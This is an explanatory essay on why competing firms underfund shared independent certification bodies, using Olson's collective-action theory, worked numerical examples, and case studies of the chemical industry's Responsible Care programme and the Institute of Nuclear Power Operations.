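# Funding independent certification bodies when competitors share the benefits

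## What a shared certification body provides, and why firms underpay for it

A certification body is an outside organisation that checks a firm or its product against a standard and reports the result. Some are companies that sell inspections for a fee. Others are charities, government offices or clubs run by an industry's own members. They matter most where buyers cannot judge quality. A shopper cannot see from the shelf whether a farmer kept to organic methods, and few patients can tell a competent dentist from a poor one. Mysliveček (2009), in *Essays on quality assurance mechanisms*, explains that buyers in such markets will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so sellers stop supplying it, even where buyers would have valued it.

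A firm that pays for independent certification usually helps its competitors too, because certification makes people more willing to trust the whole industry. Competitors that contribute nothing, which economists call free riders, benefit from that trust just as much. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, credit-rating agencies, accountants and insurers have all had to settle who pays when competitors can free-ride, and the companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same question.

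### What the body produces

Suppose four firms make the same kind of product, people half suspect it is unsafe, and a certification body starts testing it. How much each firm would pay for the testing depends on which results its competitors can use for free.

The most tangible thing a certification body produces is a verdict on one firm. A firm that passes can print the certificate on its packaging, show it to a nervous corporate customer and mention it to its insurer. Its competitors cannot use that certificate for themselves, so among firms a verdict is close to an ordinary private good, like a machine or a legal opinion. Firms buy verdicts readily, and commercial certifiers earn their living by selling them. Customers can read a published verdict for free, which is one reason the firm under examination so often pays its examiner, creating a conflict of interest.

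Once several firms carry the same label, the label acquires a reputation of its own. The label is a club good because many firms can benefit from that reputation at once without using it up, but the certification body can refuse the label to a firm that fails the test or does not pay.

Before it can test anybody, the body also has to work out what to measure, what counts as a pass, and how to stop firms from tuning the product to the test. Once these methods and standards are published, anyone can copy them. A rival can run the test in its own laboratory, another certifier can sell it, and a foreign regulator can write it into law. The methods are therefore a public good, since many can use them at once and nobody can keep them from those who did not pay. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a good as public for a group if, once one member has it, it cannot feasibly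 be withheld from the others. This includes goods that could physically be withheld but are not worth the trouble of withholding. Test methods fit this definition because the body could keep them secret, but a secret test would convince hardly anyone.

Testing also affects the whole industry's reputation. Customers, journalists and politicians seldom remember which of four firms paid for an inspection scheme, and they tend to judge all four by the conduct of any one. Public confidence is therefore a public good for the firms, because even those that didn't pay benefit from it. If testing also makes the product safer, that safety is a public good for people who never buy the product.

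The same good can be private for one group and public for another. Olson gives the example of a parade, which is free to anyone living in a tall building on the route but a private good for those who must buy a ticket for the stands. It therefore helps to ask which of a certification body's products are private, and for whom.

A certification body could fund the development of better tests by charging more for verdicts than they cost to produce. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty* (Pecorino, 2015) discusses this by-product mechanism, in which a firm sells a private good and spends the profit on a public one. The mechanism only works while nobody undercuts the certification body, and a second certifier can do so by copying the published tests, skipping the research and selling the same verdict for less.

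Organic food shows how weak a certifier's own reputation can become. A producer may sell food as organic only with a certificate from an accredited certifier. The United States had 55 of these certifiers when Mysliveček wrote, but shoppers typically learn only that a certificate exists, not who issued it. A strict certifier therefore gets little credit for its strictness, and certifiers can free-ride on one another. In Mysliveček's model, cheap certification can attract low-quality producers, depending on how good the test is, and they then share the label with the good ones. Only a high enough fee keeps them out, and the fee has to be higher when the test is worse.

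### Four firms and a bill of 12 million

Suppose each of the four firms gains 5 million dollars a year from the body, which costs 12 million a year to run. Assume for now that each firm gets the full gain whether or not it pays. Together the firms gain 20 million, which is more than the body costs, so it is worth having. No firm will fund it alone, because that firm would spend 12 million to gain 5 million. If all four split the cost equally, each pays 3 million and ends up 2 million better off.

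A firm that expects the other three to pay whether or not it does is better off staying out. The others must then pay 4 million each, which still leaves each of them 1 million ahead, while the firm that stayed out keeps its full 5 million. That is 3 million a year more than it would keep by paying, and all four firms can make the same calculation. If a second firm also drops out, the remaining two would have to pay 6 million each for a gain of 5 million, so the body closes.

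The outcome is stable if exactly three firms pay and the fourth rides free, or if nobody pays. When three firms pay, any payer that left would destroy a body that brings it 1 million net. When nobody pays, no firm can do any good by paying on its own. Each firm would prefer to be the free rider, so each has reason to wait for the others to commit. An industry can therefore go for years without a body that would bring it 8 million a year after costs.

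A government grant may simply replace money that firms were already paying. Suppose three firms pay 4 million each and the government offers another 4 million. Two firms can now cover the remaining 8 million without paying more, so the third can leave and the body's budget stays at 12 million. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed how far government provision displaces private contributions in this way. They also found that a small redistribution of wealth among existing contributors leaves the total amount of the public good unchanged, while a larger one changes who contributes and therefore the total. A grant helps more where no body exists yet, because it is easier to get two firms to agree than three.

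### When the firms take sales from each other

In most industries, a firm loses considerably when its competitors benefit, which the example so far has ignored. Suppose that each million a rival gains costs the firm 0.3 million in lost sales. The body gives each of the three rivals 5 million, or 15 million in all, which costs the firm 4.5 million. The firm's own gain shrinks from 5 million to 0.5 million, so it will refuse to pay even an equal share of 3 million.

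Rivalry creates a different problem from free riding, although from outside both look like an industry that says it supports independent testing but doesn't pay for it. Four firms that don't compete with each other want the body, but each hopes the others will pay. A contract binding all four would fix this, and a pledge that takes effect only once the others have signed might too. Four rivals would reject that contract because, even with all of them paying, each would end the year 2.5 million worse off than if the body had never existed.

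Together, the four firms gain 20 million gross from the body, but 18 million of that is business they take from one another. Their net gain as a group is only 2 million, while the body costs 12 million. The body is therefore worth its cost only if customers and the public gain at least 10 million a year from it.

The result depends on the assumed figure of 0.3. An equal share remains worth paying as long as each million a rival gains costs a firm less than about 0.13 million. In a real industry, that loss depends on where the extra sales come from. If testing persuades people to buy a product they had avoided, the market grows and the firms take little from each other. In a settled market, where nearly everyone who will ever buy already does, confidence mostly moves customers from one firm to another.

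In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson calls a shared benefit "inclusive" if it grows as more members join, and "exclusive" if its amount is fixed, so that whatever one member takes another loses. Lower taxes on an industry are inclusive, so firms lobbying for them welcome every ally. A high price in a limited market is exclusive, because only so many units will sell at that price. Walker (2001), in *An Institutional Analysis of Environmental Self-Regulation*, applied the distinction to industries that regulate themselves, where the same firms can be rivals over sales and allies in lobbying. He adds that a government may threaten to regulate an entire industry unless its performance improves. Every firm benefits if the threat is lifted, so each can leave the improvement to others. A certification body that prevents a harsh law therefore gives its firms a benefit they do not take from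 each other, but each can still free ride on the others' efforts.

Firms also rarely gain equally, and this matters because they are rivals. Suppose customers already trust one of the four firms, so the body adds only 2 million to that firm's sales while the other three still gain 5 million each. The trusted firm loses 4.5 million to its rivals, which leaves it 2.5 million worse off, so it has good reason to oppose the body even if it pays nothing.

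Firms sometimes have a reason to pay for something their competitors can use freely. In *Private Provision of a Complementary Public Good*, Schmidtke models companies that invest in open-source software because better free software raises demand for the proprietary products they sell alongside it. In his model, a new competitor can leave the existing firms better off, and public spending does not necessarily reduce what firms contribute. A firm that sells testing equipment, or consulting on how to pass, might pay for shared test methods for the same reason. Firms have less of this incentive to pay for general public confidence, unless they sell a particular product that benefits from it.

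Even if customers gain 10 million or more, they may not pay for it, because they have a free-rider problem too and there are many more of them than there are firms. In Walker's example, a consumer who wants clean air could pay more to buy from the firms that pollute least, but would breathe the same air after buying from anyone. So the extra that customers will pay for a certified product reflects what the product does for each of them, and leaves out most of what the certification does for everyone else.

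### Benefits that only payers receive

In the example of four firms without rivalry, suppose the body can withhold 4 million of the 5 million benefit from each firm that does not pay, perhaps because most of the gain comes from displaying its label. A firm outside gets 1 million, while a firm inside gets 5 million and pays 3 million, for a net gain of 2 million. A firm then has reason to pay even if it does not care about the other firms' welfare or worry about setting a bad example, because paying 3 million gets it 4 million that it could not otherwise have.

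A selective benefit is one that only contributors receive. Olson used the term "selective incentives", which included punishments as well as rewards. His test is that the reward must be worth more to a member than the member's share of the cost. In the example, the body must therefore reserve for contributors more than 3 million of the 5 million in benefits. A body that mostly sells verdicts and a label can do this, but one that mostly produces public methods and general confidence probably cannot, even if its work is very valuable.

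Olson's (2008) entry on *collective action* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* gives examples of large organisations that have lasted. Farm organisations in the United States and elsewhere got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that affiliated cooperatives and insurance companies paid to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offered journals, referrals, insurance and certification. Labour unions often made membership a condition of employment. In each case people joined for something they could not get outside, and their dues paid for work that also helped outsiders. Some experimental evidence suggests that unequal access can help. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servatka found that competition for rank raised efficiency when a public good allowed unequal access.

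A firm gets 4 million in benefits for its 3 million only once the body exists. If the body can't raise the other 9 million, the firm gets nothing for its payment. A new label is also worth little until customers recognise it, so in the early years the body may not have 4 million in benefits to withhold from firms that don't pay. Selective benefits are therefore much better at keeping members than at getting a body started.

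The combined effect of a selective benefit and rivalry is less obvious. The table shows one firm's net annual result, in millions. The other three firms pay in every row except the first.

| Situation of the firm | No rivalry | Each rival's million costs the firm 0.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| No body exists | 0 | 0 |
| It pays its equal share of 3 million | 2 | −2.5 |
| It does not pay, and nobody can withhold anything | 5 | 0.5 |
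| It does not pay, and loses 4 of its 5 million | 1 | −3.5 |

When firms are rivals, a firm faced with a working label does better by paying to join (−2.5) than by staying out (−3.5), though it would prefer that the certification body had never existed. Rivals may therefore all join a scheme that none of them would have founded, if someone else founds it. Full membership is therefore weak evidence that the industry wanted the scheme or would have paid for one unprompted.

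### Small groups, and a member large enough to pay alone

*The Logic of Collective Action* disputes a common assumption of its day, that people with a shared interest will tend to act on it. Olson considers the individual member's gain, which is F times V, where V is the whole group's gain from the shared good and F is the member's fraction of it. If the good costs C, a member will pay the entire bill when F times V exceeds C, or equivalently when F is greater than C divided by V. In the four-firm example, C is 12 and V is 20, so a firm would need more than 60 per cent of the industry's gain before it paid alone, and each firm gets 25 per cent.

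The result changes when the firms differ in size. If one firm is much larger than the rest and gains 14 million from the body, while the other three gain 2 million each, the total is still 20 million. The large firm now pays all 12 million and keeps 2 million. The small firms pay nothing and also keep 2 million each. Olson called this, with some apology for the word, the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries bear disproportionate shares of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. The large firm could threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute, but they know it would hurt itself most by doing so. Rivalry hardly alters its decision, because its competitors gain so little. Their combined gain of 6 million reduces its benefit by 0.3 times that amount, or 1.8 million, leaving 12.2 million, which still exceeds the 12 million cost.

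Even a member that funds the body alone will spend too little on it. It stops when another million would bring it less than a million in return, however much the other members would gain. Suppose another million spent on better tests would be worth 1.2 million to the industry. A large firm that receives 70 per cent of the gain would get only 0.84 million, so it would not spend the money. The body would exist, but its tests would be weaker than the industry as a whole would want.

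Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the whole cost of the shared good, as in the industry with one dominant firm. A group is "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices when one member stops paying. Such a group will get the good only through compulsion or selective incentives. Four equal firms form an "intermediate" group, where members notice when one stops paying, but the group may or may not get the good.

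A firm might keep paying because it expects the others to stop if it does, but Olson argued that this depends on the number of firms. If twenty equal firms share the same 20 million gain and 12 million bill, each gains 1 million and owes 0.6 million. If one leaves, the others' bills rise by only about 0.03 million each, which is too little to make the threat that everyone will quit in response credible. With four firms, one departure raises the others' bills by 1 million each, so they notice and may well retaliate by leaving too. A firm that foresees this might or might not keep paying, and Olson did not think theory could settle which.

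Larger groups also have to spend more on finding members, bargaining over shares and staffing an office before the body has done any work. Olson later argued that either small numbers or selective incentives can eventually be enough for a group to act. Later economists have qualified the point about numbers, noting that although each member gives less as a group grows, the total can still rise where one member's use of the good takes nothing from another's. Olson's pessimism about large groups holds up best where benefits are rivalrous, as they often are for competing firms.

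According to the theory, a concentrated industry has a fairly good chance of overcoming free riding, because a handful of large firms can watch each other and strike a bargain. Rivalry is likely to be a much harder problem, because with so few firms, each knows exactly which competitors' sales its contribution would improve.

### Green clubs and the choice of sponsor

Who founds a scheme matters if firms will join one that they would not have founded themselves. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models the choice of founder for eco-labels, schemes in which firms volunteer to meet an environmental standard and may display a logo in return. The logo's reputation is a club good for the members, and the cleaner environment is a public good for everybody.

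Each firm in the model makes one unit of a product, either conventionally or in a greener and more expensive way. Buyers will pay extra for the greener version but cannot recognise it, so without a certificate no firm makes it. The club sets one standard for all members and divides its running costs equally among them. At first the cost per member falls as the club grows, because more firms share the fixed costs. Later it rises, as inspection and administration get harder. (A label that everybody has may also lose some of its appeal to buyers, and the authors note that this would lead to the same results.)

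Suppose buyers will pay 10 extra for a certified unit and greener production costs the firm 6. That leaves 4 to cover the firm's share of the club's costs. While this share is below 4, members make a profit and more firms want to join. If the club must admit every firm that meets the standard, it grows until each member's share reaches 4 and the profit is gone.

Open entry of this kind leads to two opposing errors. A firm that joins ignores the extra cost it imposes on existing members, which tends to make the club too large. Buyers ignore the environmental benefit their purchases bring to others, which tends to keep the club too small. At one level of public benefit, the errors cancel and open entry produces the ideal club. The club is too large when the public benefit is below that level and too small when it is above.

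A government could easily correct this by charging firms to join where crowding is the worse problem and paying them to join where the public benefit is large. But governments often sponsor voluntary schemes because they lack the political support for compulsion or taxes. Van 't Veld and Kotchen therefore look mainly at a government that can only set the standard. Open entry eliminates the members' profits whatever the standard, so this government can pursue only the public benefit, and it chooses the standard that yields the most total environmental improvement.

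A campaign group wants the same thing, and in the model it ends up with the same standard and the same number of members. An industry association wants the highest profit per member. It picks the most profitable standard, given what buyers will pay, and stops admitting firms when the cost per member is at its lowest. If that cost is 1 in the example above, each member keeps a profit of 3. This means turning away qualified firms, which competition law normally forbids. Where it does, firms keep joining until the profit is gone, so the industry has no reason to start a club.

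The best sponsor depends on the size of the public benefit. When that benefit is small, most of the club's value is the extra value to its own buyers and sellers, which open entry would waste. The government should then let the industry run the club and exempt it from competition rules, even though the industry will keep the club too small. Above a certain threshold, the public benefit outweighs the members' profits, and the industry's small club with its modest standard provides too little of that benefit. The government should then run the club itself or encourage a campaign group to do so. These two options are equally good in the basic model, so any political or administrative drawback of a government scheme makes the campaign group the better choice.

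Mysliveček compared two other ways of running such a scheme: an outside certifier that maximises its own profit, and a club of producers that maximises its members' profit. If tests are perfect and free, he finds that the club, despite setting its own rules, charges the fee that is best for society as a whole, because it has no reason to overcharge its own members. The outside certifier charges too much. He cautions that real tests are expensive and make mistakes. Other research also suggests that clubs are particularly weak at enforcing standards against their own members, in which case the club's advantage could disappear.

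Enforcement also changes the results of the green-club model. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheating member only some of the time, and that the club permanently expels any firm they catch. A member stays honest only if membership is profitable enough to be worth keeping. Van 't Veld and Kotchen show that yearly profit must be at least (1 − δ)(1 − q)/q times the yearly cost of complying, where q is the chance of detection and δ is how much the firm values next year's money relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9 and compliance costs 6, the minimum profit is 2.4 when the chance of detection is 20 per cent, 0.6 when it is 50 per cent, and zero when detection is certain.

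This conflicts with open entry, which drives profit to zero. If buyers never hear of expulsions, firms keep joining past the point where cheating becomes profitable, and buyers who understand this will trust only a club with perfect inspection, which can be very expensive. A campaign group or an industry association that can limit its membership may then do better than the government, because it can keep members profitable and inspect less. If buyers do see expulsions, a firm thinking of joining a full club can foresee that one more member would lead to cheating, public expulsions and a collapse in sales, so it stays away. A government or an industry may then deliberately choose imperfect inspection to hold down the number of members. The government does best with its own club as long as the public benefit is below a certain size. Both sponsors gain from publicising expulsions.

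The model has only one club, and van 't Veld and Kotchen acknowledge that they left out imperfect competition between firms. Members harm each other only by crowding the club, not by taking each other's customers. Rivalry would probably make an industry association even more eager to exclude competitors. In the four-firm example with both rivalry and a selective benefit, excluding the fourth firm raises each remaining member's bill by 1 million but saves it 1.2 million in lost sales.

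## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's safety programme and its free riders

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster also damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a Dow Chemical vice-president who realised that a company could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer when another company had an accident.

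Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40 to 58 per cent. In industry polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from the rest. A company that made its own plants safer could therefore do little for its reputation unless its competitors did the same.

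### What members promised and what they paid

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. The association, which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, had roughly 180 members in the late 1990s, which made most of the industry's output. To belong, companies had to accept the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes contained over 100 management practices on pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of chemicals and relations with neighbours.

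The codes prescribed procedures but let each firm decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Companies funded the programme through their association dues and fees, and each paid for any changes at its own plants. The association spent millions on advertising, and members gave thousands of plant tours. But membership was cheap for a company that changed little. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox doubted the programme worked, partly because of its low cost and lack of enforcement. Responsible Care was cheap to join and at first hardly tested its members. In Mysliveček's model, that combination lets poor performers share the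 label.

Each year a company assessed its own progress, its chief executive signed the result, and the association filed it. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that in the early years only a consultant saw the individual results, and the association had hired that consultant just to add them up. Companies had no deadline for putting the codes into practice until 1996, when the association's board set one for the end of 1999 and began giving one of its committees the names of members that had fallen behind. Board members and staff then pressed those companies to do more. Some reportedly resigned, though the association said it had never expelled anyone.

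The trade association had two reasons to be lenient. Competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, and an association funded by dues does not want to lose members. Neither reason ruled out inspection by outsiders, which American nuclear operators had already accepted.

### How one firm's accident lowers another's share price

Economists and management scholars call the Dow executive's problem a shared reputation. Outsiders cannot see how carefully each company runs its plants, so they treat an accident at one as information about the others. Regulators sometimes cannot tell firms apart either. The United States government could not establish which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Even a regulator that can tell firms apart may prefer one rule for the whole industry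 because it is easier to administer.

Barnett and King measured the effect with share prices. If investors expect an accident at one company to bring stricter regulation or weaker demand for others, the others' shares should fall too. The sample covered 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they used the preceding 254 days to estimate how every firm's shares normally moved with the stock market, then added up the differences between actual and predicted returns, called "abnormal returns", until five days after the accident. For example, a share that normally follows the market exactly has an abnormal return of minus 1.5 per cent if it falls by 0.5 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent.

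A newspaper search found 359 possible accidents, of which 92 were usable. Barnett and King left out Bhopal because it was so extreme, along with accidents that hurt nobody and accidents that coincided with other news about the company. The firms that had the 92 accidents lost about 1 per cent of their value on average.

Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company also cost others in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after that. For a company worth 10 billion dollars, a competitor's accident would have cost 30 million dollars in the first period and 110 million in the second.

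Barnett and King then looked at whose accidents had become less harmful to other firms. Before the programme, an accident at an association member cost other chemical firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That difference disappeared once the programme existed. They found no significant fall in the damage from non-members' accidents. Membership also gave firms no detectable protection when an accident happened elsewhere, as members and non-members lost about the same.

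Members therefore seem to have paid for a public good, because their work protected every chemical firm from the members' accidents. Companies that stayed out got the same protection, while their own accidents damaged the industry as much as before.

The three-period comparison is the weaker part of this evidence. The study pairs firms with accidents, and only about 4 per cent of its 30,751 pairings date from before Bhopal, which implies a handful of accidents. Any other change around 1990 could also be mistaken for an effect of the programme. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect. The finding about members' accidents is stronger, because it held when they allowed for differences between individual years.

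The researchers suspect that outreach made the difference. The programme's earliest code required plant managers to tell local people about the risks and respond to their concerns, so a later accident may have surprised them less. But the researchers measured share prices, not outreach, and they note that members could have calmed the public without making their plants any cleaner.

### Members' pollution compared with non-members'

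King and Lenox tested whether the plants got cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this received a positive score,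 and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members, by 0.045 a year. This gap was statistically significant but small, given that a firm's score typically changed by about 0.4 from one year to the next. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, and the gap was no longer significant. However, this comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped its members improve, but were more cautious about saying it had made them worse.

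The contrast is plainer in the raw emissions, which are not adjusted for what is normal in each branch. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care did more for non-members than for members, perhaps by turning critics' attention towards the companies outside the programme.

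Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If the dirtiest firms are the most likely to join, members can pollute more than non-members even if the programme reduces pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that influence membership but should have no other connection with a plant's pollution. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began in 1989, since such a firm could not have joined in order to hide behind the programme. With this correction, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, relative to equivalent plants outside the programme.

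That estimate is much worse for the programme than King and Lenox's, but it assumes that long-standing members of the association did not differ from other firms in other ways that affected their pollution after 1989. This is hard to test, and they may have differed, for example in the age of their plants. If so, part of the difference in pollution would be wrongly attributed to the programme. Neither study found that members did better than non-members, which is the safer conclusion to draw from the two.

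### Staying out, and joining without doing the work

An industry scheme can fail because some firms stay outside and enjoy the better reputation that others pay for, or because some join and then do little. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls the first group free riders and the second laggards.

In 1990, more than nine in ten of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample were free riders outside the programme, but the members were the big producers. Firms that specialised in chemicals or had well-known names were also more likely to join (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised). These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so the pattern resembles Olson's account, in which large members carry a shared cost while small ones contribute nothing. Lenox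 doubts that the small firms' absence mattered much to the public.

Laggards were probably the more serious problem. Firms that polluted more than others in their own branch of the industry were more likely to join, and so were firms in the most polluting branches. Some may have joined for help, since a company that has never tried to reduce its waste has the most to learn from others. Others may have wanted a legal defence, because after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted industry practice and had not been negligent. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an arrangement attracts the worst risks. Such protection also gives a company less reason to spend money on prevention, which is known as moral hazard. Outsiders could find out which companies were members, but had no easy way to tell which of them were carrying out the programme.

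Inspections and expulsions would deal with members that lag on safety, but they also make membership more expensive, and companies that object can resign. Some reportedly did so when the association pressed them after 1996. An association that wants every company to join has to keep its demands modest, and membership is then weak evidence that a company is safe.

Non-members got the same protection as members, so it is not obvious why any company paid. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) compared two explanations using ten years of data on the chemical industry. Companies might join for a gain that only participants receive, or to sustain an institution that benefits the industry generally. The evidence fitted the second. A large company could have this motive without being altruistic if it believed the programme might collapse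 without its support, like a payer in the four-firm example whose departure would close the certification body.

Membership may still have benefited individual firms in ways that share prices do not reflect. Firms had to accept the Responsible Care codes to join the trade association, and such associations also offer training, market information and group discounts. Chemical companies also sell much of their output to each other, and Barnett and King mention accounts of large firms using their power as customers to make suppliers comply, though they note that the evidence for this consists of a few anecdotes.

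### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders can fairly object to the way King and Lenox measured the size of a plant. Their method predicts lower emissions for a smaller workforce. If two plants make the same amount of product and release the same amount of waste, but the member's plant is more automated and employs half as many people, the member's plant is scored as dirtier. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so looked worse in 1990 than they were. Those members would have had fewer easy reductions left than the figures suggested, and so would have improved more slowly. Both objections are weaker against the version of the analysis that compares each firm with itself, which also found no benefit.

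A different objection is that the programme may have influenced the comparison group. Under two of the codes, members were to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and many of those firms were outside the programme. If members taught non-members to pollute less, comparing the two would understate the programme's benefit. The faster improvement among non-members after 1990 is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with unrelated pressure from regulators and campaigners.

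Defenders can also say that the programme was never only about toxic emissions. Nash describes interviews that Howard and colleagues held at 16 mid-sized member companies in 1995. Some said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others had put senior managers and substantial resources into it. Yet nearly all had involved their employees more in local community relations, and all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. A handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. These are the companies' own accounts, from a small sample, but they cover the activities that the emissions register leaves out. They also fit Barnett and King's guess that the programme worked through outreach.

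If Responsible Care mainly improved communication, it served the chemical companies well, but people who lived near the plants gained less than the codes appeared to promise. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who protect their fishery have to leave enough fish in the water, whereas a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing what the public believes.

### Outside inspection, and who pays for it

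King and Lenox suspected that a scheme like this needs penalties administered by well-informed outsiders. The association moved slowly in that direction. In 1994 it began to offer members an optional review. A private consultancy, Verrico Associates, put together the review team from chemical industry managers and outside participants, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had a documented plan for, say, a transport accident, but did not assess whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had had a review by July 2000.

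In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford was sceptical of the programme's reviews and insisted on an independent third-party audit.

The association overhauled the programme after 2001, and independent certification began in 2005. Companies usually pay the auditors of their own management systems, and this client-pays arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Certification might still discourage laggards, because an outsider now has to vouch for the result. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so the poor results they found predate these changes.

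Distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, adopted stricter checks than the manufacturers did, and adopted them earlier. Their trade association started a similar code in 1991, largely because Responsible Care members had begun auditing them. A distributor with many suppliers faced many separate audits, each with its own rules, and a single shared inspection would replace them. In 1998 the association made on-site inspection by an outside firm compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused. A distributor that fails has a year to correct the problems and must pay for a second inspection. Unlike most Responsible Care members, distributors had a private reason to accept strict checks, since a distributor that could not satisfy its suppliers stood to lose their business.

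Even this was not enough for some manufacturers, because the inspectors checked only that a distributor had the right procedures, not whether staff followed them when, for example, unloading hazardous chemicals from a truck. Dow, Shell, ExxonMobil and others negotiated a further inspection of on-site practice for distributors of particularly hazardous chemicals. A group of 18 manufacturers pays for it and can read the report before signing or renewing a contract. Under this user-pays arrangement, the manufacturers want to hear about bad practice because they are about to hand over their own chemicals. The inspection remains voluntary for distributors, some of which do no business with those 18 companies.

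## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: a body that every operator pays for

The companies that run nuclear power plants in the United States accepted outside inspection about 25 years before the chemical manufacturers did. All the nuclear operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body in Atlanta that writes standards for running a plant, inspects plants against them and grades the results. The law does not require membership, but no operator has stayed out since INPO began in 1979.

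### Why the utilities founded it

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One of INPO's first leaders later told the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors) that by April and May many people in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. By 5 September the utilities had a draft plan, which Loftness (1979) sent to the agency's chairman, and INPO opened in December. In its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), INPO gives some of the credit for its creation to the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident. But the commission did not report until the end of October, after the utilities had drafted their plan.

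A utility could not protect itself just by running its own plant well, because an accident anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against every plant. Utilities had sunk enormous sums into reactors that had no other use. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), they committed themselves because what any one of them did affected the rest. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The fear of an accident elsewhere was reasonable. Camacho (2026) points out in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stopped an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants.

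The utilities wanted a body like INPO because they share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, but this does not explain why each of them pays for it.

### Dues, visiting inspectors and secret grades

INPO's operating budget is about 110 million dollars a year, most of it from members' dues. Its board approves the dues annually, and each member's share depends on how many sites and reactors it has. The budget averages 5 million dollars for each of the 22 current members. The country has somewhat more than 90 working reactors, so the budget comes to a little over 1 million dollars per reactor. In 2007 INPO had 27 members and a budget of 81.6 million dollars.

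The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* list most of INPO's income as contributions, which stayed between 102 million and 113 million dollars every year from 2013 to 2024. Members also lend INPO about a third of its technical employees, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected the industry to supply another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

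Many of those people inspect plants. A full review brings 18 to 25 specialists to a site, including working engineers and operators from other utilities. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, radiation protection, training and the quality of management. They compare what they find with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than federal law. A smaller team visits midway between full reviews, so each plant has a major inspection roughly every two years. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his agency does.

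The inspectors give the plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5, and explain their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Neither INPO nor the utility may give the report to outsiders, apart from a few agreed recipients. INPO argues that staff would otherwise stop talking frankly to inspectors. Member utilities also agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits.

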